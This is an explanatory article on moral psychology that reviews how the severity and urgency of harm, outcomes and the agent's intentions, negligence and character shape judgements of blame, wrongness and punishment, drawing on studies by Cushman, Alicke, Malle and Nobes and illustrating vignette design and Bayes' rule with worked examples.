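# How the severity and urgency of harm weigh against the agent in moral judgement

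## What people judge, and what can change the judgement

Psychologists use "moral judgement" to mean a person's evaluation of an action, an outcome or another person against a moral norm. People judging a harmful act can consider who acted and why, what that person did, and what resulted, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much each of these counts. In some experiments, the size of the harm affects people's judgements more than the agent's character or motive does, while in others intention matters most. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers asked different questions, described different kinds of harm, and varied the harm by different amounts. The same problems of interpretation arise when researchers put moral cases to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in words.

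In 1992, the psychologist Mark Alicke used a story about a driver who speeds home and crashes into another car, and changed only the reason for the hurry. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the driver wants to hide an anniversary gift in one version and cocaine in the other. The story could be extended by keeping the gift and changing the driving, so that the driver either goes slightly over the limit on a clear road or runs a red light. Another extension could keep both the gift and the driving but change the result, so that the other motorist either walks away with a bruise or dies.

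Changing the motive can affect *agent assessment*, which is whatever a judge (anyone who forms a verdict, not only a court official) concludes about the actor: character, motive, intention, the care taken, or the kind of agent it is. The *deed* is the act itself, such as running the light, apart from who did it and what followed. *Severity* is how bad a harm is, whether it has happened or is only threatened. *Stakes* are how much good or harm depends on what someone does, so the stakes are high when a driver races past a school at closing time, even if every child gets home safely.

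People judge the agent separately from the deed. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment whose participants thought it right to kill one person to save others, but still thought badly of someone who *wanted* to do the killing. People separate the agent from the outcome less cleanly. When they learn that the other motorist died, they may decide that the driver must have been careless, and so infer *negligence*, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A different outcome can then change their verdict by changing what they believe about the agent.

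### Four questions about the same act

Researchers have asked people whether an act was wrong, whether it was permissible, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserves. People don't keep the answers apart in everyday talk. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested whether these judgements depend on the same facts. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes that heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the metal burns the partner or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories and gave every participant one version of each. A separate group of 160 people answered each question, on a seven-point scale.

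| Judgement | Question, as put for Jenny | Explained by belief | Explained by desire | Explained by whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | "How wrong was Jenny's behavior?" | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | "Jenny's behavior was:" (permissible to forbidden) | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | "How much should Jenny be punished?" | 38% | 30% | 20% |

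The percentages are shares of the variation in average ratings across the versions of a story. What Jenny believed mattered most for every question. Whether anyone got hurt had little effect on ratings of wrongness or permissibility, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings of blame and punishment.

One explanation is that the questions are about different things. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that wrongness applies to an intentional action, whereas blame applies to a person and can cover everything that happened, including accidents. People naturally ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but when Malle searched a billion-word collection of American English, he found no instance of anyone asking how wrong "what happened" was. Permissibility usually comes up before the act, when someone is still deciding. A judgement about punishment is a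 recommendation about what to do to the agent, and it tends to follow from blame.

Malle also reports studies in which people's ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly alike. He suspects that when people rate everything on a scale after the fact, they may read each question as the same request for disapproval. His own evidence that these judgements differ comes from the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway train from several people towards one. When asked beforehand, 65 per cent of participants said diverting the train was permissible. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of those who learned that the agent had diverted the train should have called it wrong, but 49 per cent did. A finding about "moral judgement" is therefore hard to use without knowing which question people answered and when.

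### Harm done and harm to be prevented

In an example from Cushman, Hal and Peter drink beer at the same bar, drive off drunk and lose control on the slick road. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. Cushman wrote that in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. This is a case of *harm done*, in which people judge the agent after the harm has happened and greater severity tends to increase condemnation. An *outcome effect* is a difference in judgement between two cases that differ only in how things turned out. Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of *moral luck*. A person has good or bad moral luck when others judge them differently because of something outside their control.

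Most people say that lying is wrong, but Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) observe in *Deciphering moral intuition* that people may reluctantly accept a lie told to a serial killer about where his intended victims are. This is a case of *harm to be prevented*, in which breaking a rule could avert the harm. The worse the threatened harm, the more acceptable breaking the rule tends to become.

Severe harm can count against an agent who causes it or in favour of one who acts to prevent it. In its review of earlier work, *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) treats both effects as evidence that severity matters. It cites studies in which observers judged the agent more harshly as a victim's injuries grew worse. It also cites studies of sacrificing one person to save many, where the deaths averted count in the agent's favour, and the sacrifice became less acceptable as the number killed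 approached the number saved.

The severity of harm can both excuse an agent and increase the blame in the same case. Suppose the speeding driver is taking a bleeding passenger to hospital and hits a cyclist on the way. A worse wound makes the speeding easier to accept, while a worse injury to the cyclist is likely to bring the driver more blame. The driver knew about the wound when choosing to speed, so it counts as a reason for that choice. The collision happened afterwards, so it could not have been a reason to speed.

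This also removes an apparent conflict with Cushman's figures. Judgements of permissibility hardly changed with the outcome in his experiment, but that outcome depended on whether a partner happened to let go, which is different from a harm that the agent can foresee and avert. According to Malle, when participants in the trolley study explained their answers, those who had judged permissibility mostly cited good or bad consequences, while those who had judged wrongness referred more to norms and to the agent's state of mind.

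### What "urgent" can mean

From here on, *urgency* means how little time is left to act before the harm occurs. In one highly urgent story by Dubljević and colleagues, a jewel thief has hijacked an eight-seat plane and, growing nervous, points his gun from one passenger to another. A shot could bring the plane down, and a martial arts instructor on board must decide at once whether to calm the thief or cripple him with a blow. Every version of the story has the same deadline, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much the deadline affects people's judgements.

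The deadline for acting to prevent a harm is different from the harm's immediacy, which is how soon it arrives. After a bite from a rabid dog, treatment has to begin quickly, but the illness may take months to appear, so the case is urgent although the harm is distant. A flood that will reach a valley within the hour is immediate, but if nobody can stop it or get people out, there is no urgent decision to make.

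Time pressure can also affect the person judging. Kupfer and colleagues review experiments in which people had to judge quickly or while doing a second task. Under these conditions, people rely more on visible outcomes and less on what the agent was thinking. They can still tell whether a harm was accidental, but they judge accidents more harshly. The extra mental load has little effect on how they judge failed attempts to harm. A hurried juror might therefore be harder on someone who hurt another person by accident. These experiments don't show whether a hurried driver deserves more leniency, because they put pressure on the judge rather than the agent.

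### How to read a factorial vignette

Most of the evidence comes from *factorial vignettes*, short stories whose details the researcher varies independently. Each detail that varies is a factor, and each form it takes is a level. Jenny's story has three factors with two levels each, so it has eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). Because every level of one factor appears with every level of the others, a researcher can measure the effect of each factor separately. *Designing Vignette Experiments* points out that the researcher can also test whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

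The table below gives invented average ratings of blame for Alicke's driver, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Other motorist has a bruise | Other motorist dies |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was hiding a gift | 2 | 6 |
| Driver was hiding cocaine | 5 | 7 |

A death instead of a bruise adds 4 points of blame for the driver with the gift and 2 for the driver with the cocaine, so the average effect of the outcome is 3 points. Changing the motive from a gift to cocaine adds 3 points when there is only a bruise and 1 when there is a death, so the average effect of the motive is 2 points. Numbers like these, which measure how far the rating moves when a factor changes from one level to the other, are called *coefficients*.

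The motive's effect is not the same in both columns, and that is an *interaction*: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the two effects, 1 minus 3, or −2. Working with the outcome instead gives the same answer, 2 minus 4. One can write the whole table as an equation:

blame = 2 + 3 × cocaine + 4 × death − 2 × cocaine × death

"Cocaine" and "death" each equal 1 in the versions that contain them and 0 in the others. When both are present, the sum is 2 + 3 + 4 − 2 = 7, which is the figure in the bottom right corner.

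The coefficients in the equation are 3 and 4, not the average effects, 2 and 3. When an equation includes an interaction and the levels are coded 0 and 1, each factor's own coefficient gives its effect only where the other factor is 0. People can misread published tables if they overlook this. In another story by Dubljević and colleagues, a man who may have syphilis has either been loyal to his wife or cheated on her. Loyalty raised the acceptability of his conduct by 1.86 points on a ten-point scale in the analysis without interactions, and by 1.07 when the same data were analysed with them. The smaller figure is the effect of loyalty in the versions where he lies to his wife and both fall ill.

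### What "outweighs" can mean

In the invented table, the outcome has a larger average effect than the motive, 3 points against 2. But the outcome ranged from a bruise to a death, about as far as it could go, while the motive ranged only from hiding a present to hiding drugs. If the outcome had ranged from a bruise to a sprained wrist, and the motive from being late for dinner to wanting to run someone down, the motive would probably have had a clearly larger effect. The table therefore doesn't show that people care more about outcomes than about motives, since the same people with the same values could have produced both results.

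*Invariance of the weight parameter in information integration* (1976) reports an experiment in which people rated students from their midterm and final exam scores. For some raters the final scores were spread twice as widely as the midterm scores, and for others the reverse was true. According to its analysis, the relative effect of a piece of information depends jointly on the weight people give it and the range over which it varies. Asking people directly which factor matters more does not avoid this problem. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, a study of how people assign weights, found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all, although a sound weight should increase with it.

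Cushman's percentages are good evidence that outcomes affect judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness, because the stories were identical for both questions. They are much weaker evidence about how much outcomes matter in general, since the 22 per cent for blame comes from comparing injuries such as a burned hand or a broken ankle with no injury at all. If an experiment compares a death with a minor vice, its design almost guarantees that the outcome will appear to matter more.

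"Severity outweighs the agent" has a second ambiguity. It may mean that severity has the larger effect, or that severity makes the agent's effect smaller. If the 7 in the invented table were a 9, the outcome would add 4 points whatever the motive, and the cocaine motive would add 3 points after either a death or a bruise. Severity would still have the larger effect, but it would no longer reduce the effect of the motive. A scale that stops at 7, as Cushman's did, can blur this difference. Participants who wanted to give a 9 would have to give a 7, and severity would seem to reduce the motive's effect only because the scale had no higher numbers.

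Conversely, the agent can matter more than the harm overall, yet matter less as the harm grows. Li and colleagues found something close to this. Across six stories of harm, people's ratings of how intentional the act was predicted blame far better than their ratings of the harm did, with standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26. (Standardising puts both on a common scale, but the coefficients still depend on the range of each rating.) In a later experiment, a man takes colleagues out for sushi, either believing the tuna is fresh or knowing that it is not. When outside observers judged him, intention predicted blame less strongly if the colleagues fell dangerously ill than if they only had diarrhoea.

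## The view that bad outcomes raise blame directly

People usually blame an agent more when the harm is serious than when it is slight, and the simplest explanation is that they are reacting to the harm itself. On this view, the outcome disturbs observers or makes them look for whoever caused it, and they blame the agent more as a result, even without inferring that the agent was careless or malicious. Psychologists who hold this view disagree about why this happens and whether it is a mistake.

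### Accidents that frighten the observer

In 1966 the social psychologist Elaine Walster observed that people have no real control over many things that happen to them, such as catching measles just before an exam or losing a whole community to a flood. People who hear of an accident mostly sympathise with the victim. But if the accident was serious and they think about it for long enough, they begin to feel that the victim could have avoided it, perhaps by building further from the river.

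Walster told participants about a car that rolls down a hill. According to Schmidtgoessling (1978), in *Effects of Foreseeability, Ambiguity of Causality, and Severity of Outcome*, participants held the owner more responsible when the car injured onlookers than when nobody got hurt. Walster's explanation became known as the *defensive attribution hypothesis*, where "attribution" means deciding who or what caused an event. On this view, observers can put a small loss down to bad luck without much discomfort, but doing the same with a terrible loss means accepting that it could happen to them. They can avoid that thought by deciding that the owner is careless in a way that they are not, or by holding someone responsible, which makes the accident seem preventable.

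Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Schmidtgoessling lists several studies, including one by Walster herself, in which people did not assign more responsibility for more severe outcomes, and some in which they assigned less. In Schmidtgoessling's own experiment, 200 female students listened to recorded accounts of an accident, and overall they assigned no more responsibility when the outcome was severe.

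Kelly Shaver revised the hypothesis in 1970. He thought that some of the stories, about mudslides in California and government projects in Nevada, were too remote from students' lives to threaten them. Oksner (1977), in *Effects of Personal Similarity and Situational Possibility on Attributions of Personal Responsibility*, sets out Shaver's revised predictions. Observers who could end up in the same situation and resemble the person involved will blame chance, because they would not want to be blamed if it happened to them. Observers who could end up there but don't resemble the person will exaggerate that person's responsibility. If observers are unlikely to face the situation, neither distortion should appear.

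Oksner describes a 1973 test by Chaikin and Darley in which participants who expected to be either supervisors or workers in a joint task watched a recording of a supervisor causing an accident. The future supervisors attributed the accident to chance more than the future workers did, and when the consequences were severe, people were especially reluctant to blame someone in the position they expected to occupy. Shaver's version therefore keeps the self-protective motive but drops the general rule that worse accidents bring more blame, since a severe outcome can make people more lenient if they expect to be in the agent's place.

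### Alicke's culpable control model

Mark Alicke's version of the view does not depend on observers fearing for themselves. One of the experiments behind it, which he ran with Davis in 1989, used a story about a man named Peter Garmess. Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He fetches his gun, opens his daughter's door, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man named Lawrence Drake. In one version Drake is a burglar who has been to prison three times for robbery. In the other he is innocent, a family friend according to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, who report these average ratings on scales from 0 to 10:

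| | Drake is a burglar | Drake is a family friend |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 3.61 | 5.78 |
| Punishment | 2.53 | 4.53 |

Garmess knows and does the same things in both versions, yet the victim's identity changes each rating by about two points. A man dies either way, so the physical harm is equally severe, but people differ in how bad they think the death is depending on who died. Since no version has a neutral victim, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from extra blame for killing a friend and how much from leniency towards someone who killed a burglar. People could also call Garmess careless for shooting at a shadow, so later experimenters changed his weapon.

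Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, explains such results with the culpable control model. In this model, people who judge a harmful event consider three kinds of control: whether the agent acted freely and on purpose, how far the act caused the harm, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw the harm. Lawyers and moral philosophers ask much the same questions. Alicke agrees that ordinary people ask them deliberately, but he argues that a quick and largely unconscious reaction, which he calls a *spontaneous evaluation*, influences their answers. People may react to the outcome, to the agent's motive, or to something irrelevant, such as the agent's race or how likeable the victim was. A negative reaction makes them want to blame whoever provoked it most, and they then handle the evidence in a way that supports that blame.

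People judging a harmful act may accept weaker evidence against the agent. Alicke cites an experiment by Kassin and Garfield in which participants read the transcript of a murder trial. Those who then watched a video of the crime scene set a lower standard for conviction than those who watched a video of a different crime scene or no video.

People may also see the same evidence differently when they know the outcome was bad. In a 1994 study, participants read about a psychiatrist who had to decide whether to release a patient, and learned whether the decision turned out well or badly. They then rated whether various facts, such as the patient's earlier conviction for assaulting a man in a bar, were good reasons to release him or to keep him. When the decision had turned out badly, they thought the facts better supported the option the psychiatrist had rejected. Alicke interprets Walster's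 experiment in the same way. Her participants had learned that the owner might not have set the handbrake properly, and he thinks the injuries made this possible lapse look more negligent.

Finally, people may look for evidence that supports blame. Mazzocco and Alicke wrote a story in which four teenagers ask a subway passenger for money, and he feels threatened and shoots one of them dead. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members, and others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. There were four witness statements, two favouring the prosecution and two the defence, and participants could read three of them. Of those who thought the teenagers were athletes, 75 per cent chose to read more statements for the prosecution than for the defence, compared with 40 per cent of those who thought they were gang members.

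In *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) describe blame as a hypothesis that people form at once and may then revise. A hiker hit in the face by a branch is angry for a moment, then realises that the person in front didn't know anyone was so close, and holds no grudge. Excuses can therefore still reduce blame in this model. Alicke and his colleagues argue that it makes sense to blame first and revise later because it is usually safer to suspect hostility where there is none than to miss it. Alicke expects the distortion to be smallest when the evidence is clear, as when someone causes damage during an epileptic seizure, and largest when the evidence is ambiguous and emotions are strong.

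The evidence for the middle of this sequence has a gap. If a bad outcome raises blame by distorting what people believe about the agent's control, the change in those beliefs should account for the change in blame. In another experiment from 1994, a homeowner shoots a supposed intruder who turns out to be either a violent criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. When the victim was the boyfriend, participants rated the two beers the homeowner had drunk and his bad mood as more important causes. But these ratings did not explain the extra blame, and Alicke concluded that people had blamed the homeowner first and adjusted their judgements of the causes afterwards. Alicke and colleagues say that judgements of cause or intention account for the effect on blame in some of their studies but not in others. They are more worried by the cases where people adjust their reasons afterwards, because better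 evidence would then be unlikely to change the verdict.

These cases also best fit the idea of a *direct* effect, because the outcome appears to change blame without first changing what people believe about the agent. But that conclusion depends on whether the researchers measured all the relevant beliefs. Participants who discounted the beer could still have thought that the homeowner should have looked before firing.

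### Cushman's two processes

In Cushman's experiment with Jenny and the welded metal, the outcome affected judgements of blame much more than judgements of wrongness. Cushman takes this as a sign that people judge harmful acts in two ways at once. They start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from the act and consider what the agent believed and wanted. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on the agent's beliefs and desires, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm.

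This would also explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions. Developmental psychologists who followed Jean Piaget usually asked whether someone had been bad or naughty, and found that adults judge mainly by intentions. Attribution researchers asked about blame and punishment, and concluded that people begin by considering who caused the harm. According to Cushman, each group had correctly described a different kind of judgement.

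Cushman found that Jenny's beliefs and desires mattered just as much when nobody was hurt. This counts against the usual version of the theory that a single process weighs causes and intentions together and gives causes more weight for blame. That version treats causing harm as a condition of blame, so Jenny's intentions should hardly matter if nobody gets burned. Cushman suspected that without any harm, people never look for a cause, so they base their verdict on the agent's state of mind.

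To test this, he rewrote the stories so that someone always got hurt. In the new version, Jenny's partner lets go of her piece of metal but burns a hand picking up another hot piece. If the injury makes people look for its cause, they should see that Jenny didn't cause it and let her off, even if she had meant to burn her partner. The table compares the share of variation in ratings explained by the outcome in the original stories with the share explained by causation in the new ones.

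| Judgement | Original stories: harm or no harm | New stories: agent or something else causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 3% | 6% |
| Blame | 22% | 56% |
| Punishment | 20% | 36% |

As Cushman had predicted, people gave less blame and punishment to an agent who tried and failed to harm someone if the victim got hurt in some other way than if nobody got hurt. Ratings of wrongness did not show this pattern.

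He then asked people to choose a prison sentence for the agent in a single story. A runner named Brown believes that his rival Smith is fatally allergic to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith has no such allergy. In one version Smith finishes the salad unharmed, and in the other he dies of an allergic reaction to hazelnuts that were already in it. Of the 200 people who read each version, 34.5 per cent gave Brown no prison time when Smith died, compared with 19.5 per cent when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample, with 100 people for each version, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Those who did punish Brown gave similar sentences in both versions, though Cushman warns that this all-or-nothing pattern comes from one pair of stories. He attributes the greater leniency when Smith died to *blame blocking*, in which the search for a cause ends at the hazelnuts and some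 people never consider what Brown was trying to do.

A death made people more lenient here, which counts against the simple claim that bad outcomes raise blame. In Cushman's account, blame rises when the agent caused the harm.

Cushman thinks the search for causes develops first in childhood, and that attention to the agent's mind later restrains it without replacing it. A later study with children by Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) gives this some support. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study examines development of perception of morality* (2013) describes a story from the study in which an apple rolls unnoticed into one character's basket, while another character tries to steal an apple and fails. Older children were more likely to consider intentions when deciding on punishment, but they still gave intentions more weight when deciding who was naughty. Cushman and colleagues also cite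 several studies in which adults' judgements remained sensitive to outcomes, sometimes even when nobody intended harm.

### Side effects and intention

People take intention into account when they judge, but Kupfer and colleagues point out that they also infer the agent's state of mind from the outcome. The best-known evidence comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who studied side effects that an agent foresees but does not aim at. Suppose a mayor widens a road to speed up traffic, after an engineer warns that the work will flood some nearby cottages and the mayor replies that only the traffic matters. Now suppose the engineer says the work will protect the cottages from flooding, and the mayor gives the same reply. Knobe found that people are more willing to say that an agent brought about a side effect intentionally when it is bad than when it is good.

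In both versions the mayor foresees the effect and doesn't care about it. If people judged his intention before making a moral judgement, they should give the same answer in both. Instead, the badness of the effect seems to change how they assess the agent. Cushman mentions this problem when he explains why his stories vary belief and desire separately.

Alicke and colleagues attribute the finding to people's dislike of a decision maker who shows no concern about doing harm. They report a similar result for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. In the scenario, Joan secretly puts a sedative in a friend's drink before the friend's job interview, either to help her get the job or to ruin her chances, and the friend has an allergic reaction. People saw the reaction as more intentional, and blamed Joan more for it, when she had wanted her friend to fail. Because the reaction is the same in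 both versions, the result shows that a bad motive can affect judgements of intention, but it doesn't test whether a bad outcome can.

The agent in Knobe's study knows about the outcome in advance, and ignoring a warning of harm may reveal a callousness that ignoring the promise of a benefit does not. Knobe's finding is therefore weaker evidence about cases like Garmess's, where the agent learns the bad news only after acting. Alicke and colleagues describe a study closer to Garmess's case, in which a hijacker forces a pilot at gunpoint to fly to Cuba. People thought the pilot had more control, and deserved more blame, if the flight happened to reunite him with a girlfriend, although the gun left him no more freedom in that version.

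### Bias or normal judgement

Alicke thinks outcome effects are a bias, because people mean to judge by control and foresight but their reaction to the harm distorts their judgement. With Mazzocco and Davis, he wrote that the tendency is "difficult to reconcile with any standards of judgmental rationality or reasonableness". Cushman thinks outcomes affect blame because one of the two processes behind it is a search for the cause of harm. Someone who blames the drunk driver who killed a girl more than the one who hit a tree need not have misread any evidence, and can consistently say that both drivers acted equally wrongly.

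The two models also fit different results. Cushman's does not obviously explain why the psychiatrist's critics changed their reading of the facts, or why the participants went looking for prosecution witnesses. Causation alone does not explain the Garmess ratings either, because Garmess causes a death in both versions. The model would need to add that how bad the death seems affects the search for a cause. The poisoned salad is harder to explain with Alicke's model. Brown's plan is equally vicious and equally ineffective in both versions, and a reader upset by Smith's death should want to blame Brown more, yet more people let him off when Smith dies.

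## The view that outcomes matter as evidence about the agent

Some psychologists think that people use a bad outcome to work out what the agent did, knew or is like, and blame the agent for that. For example, drivers who watch the road kill fewer people than drivers who watch their phones, so when a driver kills a cyclist, the death is a reason to suspect that the driver wasn't paying attention. These psychologists doubt that bad outcomes usually raise blame directly. On their view, severity can still change the verdict, but mostly by changing how people assess the agent.

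### The Path Model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, start from the idea that blame is a social act. Blaming can damage the person blamed, so others expect the blamer to have grounds. People may be able to call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but they have to give reasons for saying that someone deserves blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame. According to Malle and colleagues, the expectation that people justify blame also affects private judgement, because people look for the facts they would need to defend their verdict.

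Their Path Model arranges those facts as a sequence of questions. An observer notices that an event has broken a norm and asks whether a person caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether that person meant to. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blames the agent lightly if they justify the act, as self-defence can, and heavily if they don't. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the harm, and whether the agent could have foreseen it and was physically able to stop it.

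Suppose a driver hits a cyclist by accident. Everyone knows that drivers ought to avoid cyclists, so an observer will mostly want to know whether this driver could have seen the cyclist in time. If the driver had swerved on purpose, the observer would want to know why.

People can judge someone without working through every step. Anyone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he didn't do it on purpose and that he ought to have remembered. So a quick verdict doesn't prove that someone judged without considering the agent, since it may already have been clear from the story what the agent intended and ought to have done.

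Malle and colleagues tested the order by giving people brief descriptions of bad events and letting them ask for whatever they wanted to know. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what had caused it. Those who knew that a person had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew that it was intentional asked about the person's reasons. The pattern was less clear for unintentional harms, where people often asked whether the agent could have prevented the harm but also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In a second version, people accepted or refused particular pieces of information, and the same order appeared even when they had only two seconds to decide.

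Another experiment used sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants first rated Eric's blame, then learned either that he could have prevented the injury or that he had a reason for causing it. A reason implies that he acted on purpose, so participants who learned of one had to reconsider whether the injury was an accident. They took longer to revise their ratings than those who learned he could have prevented it, as the model predicts.

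Severity has two roles in the model. It helps determine which norm the agent has broken, because killing a pedestrian violates a stricter norm than bumping into one. In this role, severity can affect blame without being evidence about the agent. It can also serve as such evidence, and Malle and colleagues put more weight on this second role. They think it reasonable to assume that worse accidents usually follow from less attention or weaker precautions, and worse deliberate harms from worse motives. They also think outcome effects are small, and cite a review of earlier studies in which severity had an average correlation of only 0.17 with blame, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That average depends on how widely the harm varied in those studies.

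Character can serve as evidence in the same way. In an experiment by Nadler and McDonnell, oxygen tanks explode in Sam Norton's garden shed and kill a teenager from the neighbourhood. In different versions of the story, Norton was storing the oxygen for his medical supply business, for his daughter's lung disease, or to give illegally to the football players he coached. People blamed him more when the oxygen was for the players, and less when it was for his daughter, than when it was for his business. Malle and colleagues argue that a general desire to blame would not explain why a good reason lowered blame. They would likewise doubt that such a desire explains how people judged Alicke's driver with the cocaine, whom they may have imagined driving faster and less attentively than the driver with the gift. Alicke's experiment did not measure whether people imagined this, so it does not rule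 out either explanation.

Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied that judging blame may be a two-way process in which people repeatedly imagine how things could have gone differently and reconsider what caused what. The experiments on order are compatible with this, because they show which facts people ask for first, and an early impression of blame could still affect how people interpret the answers. Four further studies by Monroe and Malle limit how strong that influence can be. Participants who had already blamed someone lowered their ratings after hearing mitigating facts as readily as others raised theirs after hearing aggravating ones. They also ended up at the same average level of blame as people who received all the facts at once.

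### Carelessness inferred from the outcome

Nobes and colleagues agree that people judge accidents by what the agent should and could have done. But they think outcomes often have a large effect on these judgements, and that a theory of blame should explain this effect. Their negligence account makes three claims.

On this view, people judge accidents mainly by how careless they think the agent was. Two drivers may both want to get home without hurting anyone, and both may kill a pedestrian, but people judge the one who was speeding and using a phone much more harshly than the one who took every reasonable precaution. A theory that considers only intentions and outcomes can't explain this difference, because both are the same for the two drivers.

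The second claim is that people tend to assume an agent was careless when a story leaves out how careful the agent was. In one experiment by Nobes and Martin, participants rated such an agent just as negligent as one whom the story described as negligent. Many well-known stories leave this out. For example, Cushman did not say whether Jenny took precautions before she welded the metal, so readers may have thought that she should have asked the teacher about the heat or told her partner to wear gloves.

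The third claim is that people assume more carelessness when the outcome is worse. If so, readers who learned that Jenny's partner got burned blamed her more than did readers who learned that the partner had let go in time, because the first group thought she had been more careless. Cushman's ratings would be the same whether people were reacting to the burn or to the carelessness they inferred from it.

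Nobes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research in Fiji. In one story, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face. People on the Yasawa islands judged accidental harms like this more severely than failed attempts to harm someone, and the Fiji researchers concluded that Yasawans give more weight to outcomes than to intentions. But Yasawans may instead expect people to look where they are going, and may think very badly of those who don't. The Fiji researchers did not measure perceived negligence, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

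Alicke's culpable control model predicts the same link between outcomes and ratings of negligence, but in that model people blame the agent first, and the blame then raises their ratings of negligence. The negligence account also does not fully explain punishment, since Nobes and colleagues found an effect of outcome on punishment that perceived carelessness could not account for.

### Hindsight and new information

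Markus Kneer and his colleagues explain the third claim by *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. Someone who knows that a crash occurred thinks the driving was more dangerous, and so considers the driver more negligent and more to blame. Someone who hears that the same driver got home safely sees less danger in the same trip. On this account, people judge the agent's care, as they should, but against a risk they have overestimated.

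Nobes and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation, that a bad outcome can draw readers' attention to a risk that was already there. They use the story of Peter Garmess, who shoots at a moving shadow in his daughter's bedroom and kills a man. Most readers assume, as Garmess does, that there is a burglar upstairs. If the man turns out to be a burglar, readers have no reason to question that assumption, and may never realise that Garmess could have shot someone harmless. If the man was innocent, they have to reconsider, and may now think that Garmess should have called out first.

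When Kneer and colleagues told participants about both possible outcomes, the outcome had less effect on ratings of negligence and blame. They took this as evidence of hindsight bias. Nobes and colleagues point out that their own explanation also predicts the smaller effect, because participants who know both possible outcomes all have the same reason to consider the risk.

### How much a crash can reveal

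Bayes' rule is a formula for how far to revise a belief given new evidence, and it can be used to work out when a bad outcome is good evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 drivers are careless, and that 5 per cent of careless drivers crash in a year, compared with 1 per cent of careful ones. Suppose also that one in ten crashes by careless drivers kills someone, because they tend to be going faster, compared with one in forty crashes by careful drivers. These invented figures give the following results.

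| | Careless drivers | Careful drivers | Share who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| No crash | 1,900 | 7,920 | 19% |
| Any crash | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Crash without a death | 90 | 78 | 54% |
| Fatal crash | 10 | 2 | 83% |

Bayes' rule gives the figure for any crash directly:

P(careless | crash) = P(crash | careless) × P(careless) ÷ P(crash) = 0.05 × 0.20 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 0.56

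P(careless | crash) is the probability that a driver who has crashed is careless. The 0.018 is the share of all drivers who crash, 180 out of 10,000.

An observer who knows only that a driver crashed should therefore raise the probability of carelessness from 20 to 56 per cent, and to 83 per cent if the crash was fatal. A safe journey home is almost no evidence either way, because most careless drivers also get home safely. The further increase after a death assumes that careless drivers have worse crashes. If one crash in ten were fatal for both careful and careless drivers, a death would add no evidence of carelessness, and the probability would stay at 56 per cent.

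Now suppose a camera in the car shows that the driver was careful throughout. The probability that the driver was careless is then zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero however many people died. If the camera shows that the driver was careless, the probability stays at 1. If people blame drivers only for carelessness, they should equally blame two drivers known to have taken the same care, even if only one of them killed someone.

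This only holds if the observer is certain. An observer who is 95 per cent sure that the driver was careful gives carelessness a 5 per cent probability. With the figures above, a fatal crash should raise that to about 51 per cent. Readers of a story who are merely told that the driver was careful may have enough doubt for the outcome to matter.

People can also know exactly what the driver did but be unsure how dangerous it was. If the camera shows the car entering a wet bend at 40 miles an hour, a crash is some evidence that 40 was too fast. But negligence depends on what a reasonable driver could have known when approaching the bend. Observers are right to take the crash into account if it reminds them of a danger the driver should have noticed. If it reveals something nobody could have known, such as oil under the water, holding that against the driver is the mistake Kneer and his colleagues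 describe.

### Judging the person through the deed

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people often care more about what an agent is like in general than about how the agent behaved on one occasion. They compare people to virtue ethicists, who think morality is primarily about having good traits. A lack of empathy or honesty lasts longer than a single act, so anyone who has to live or work with the agent has good reason to find out about it.

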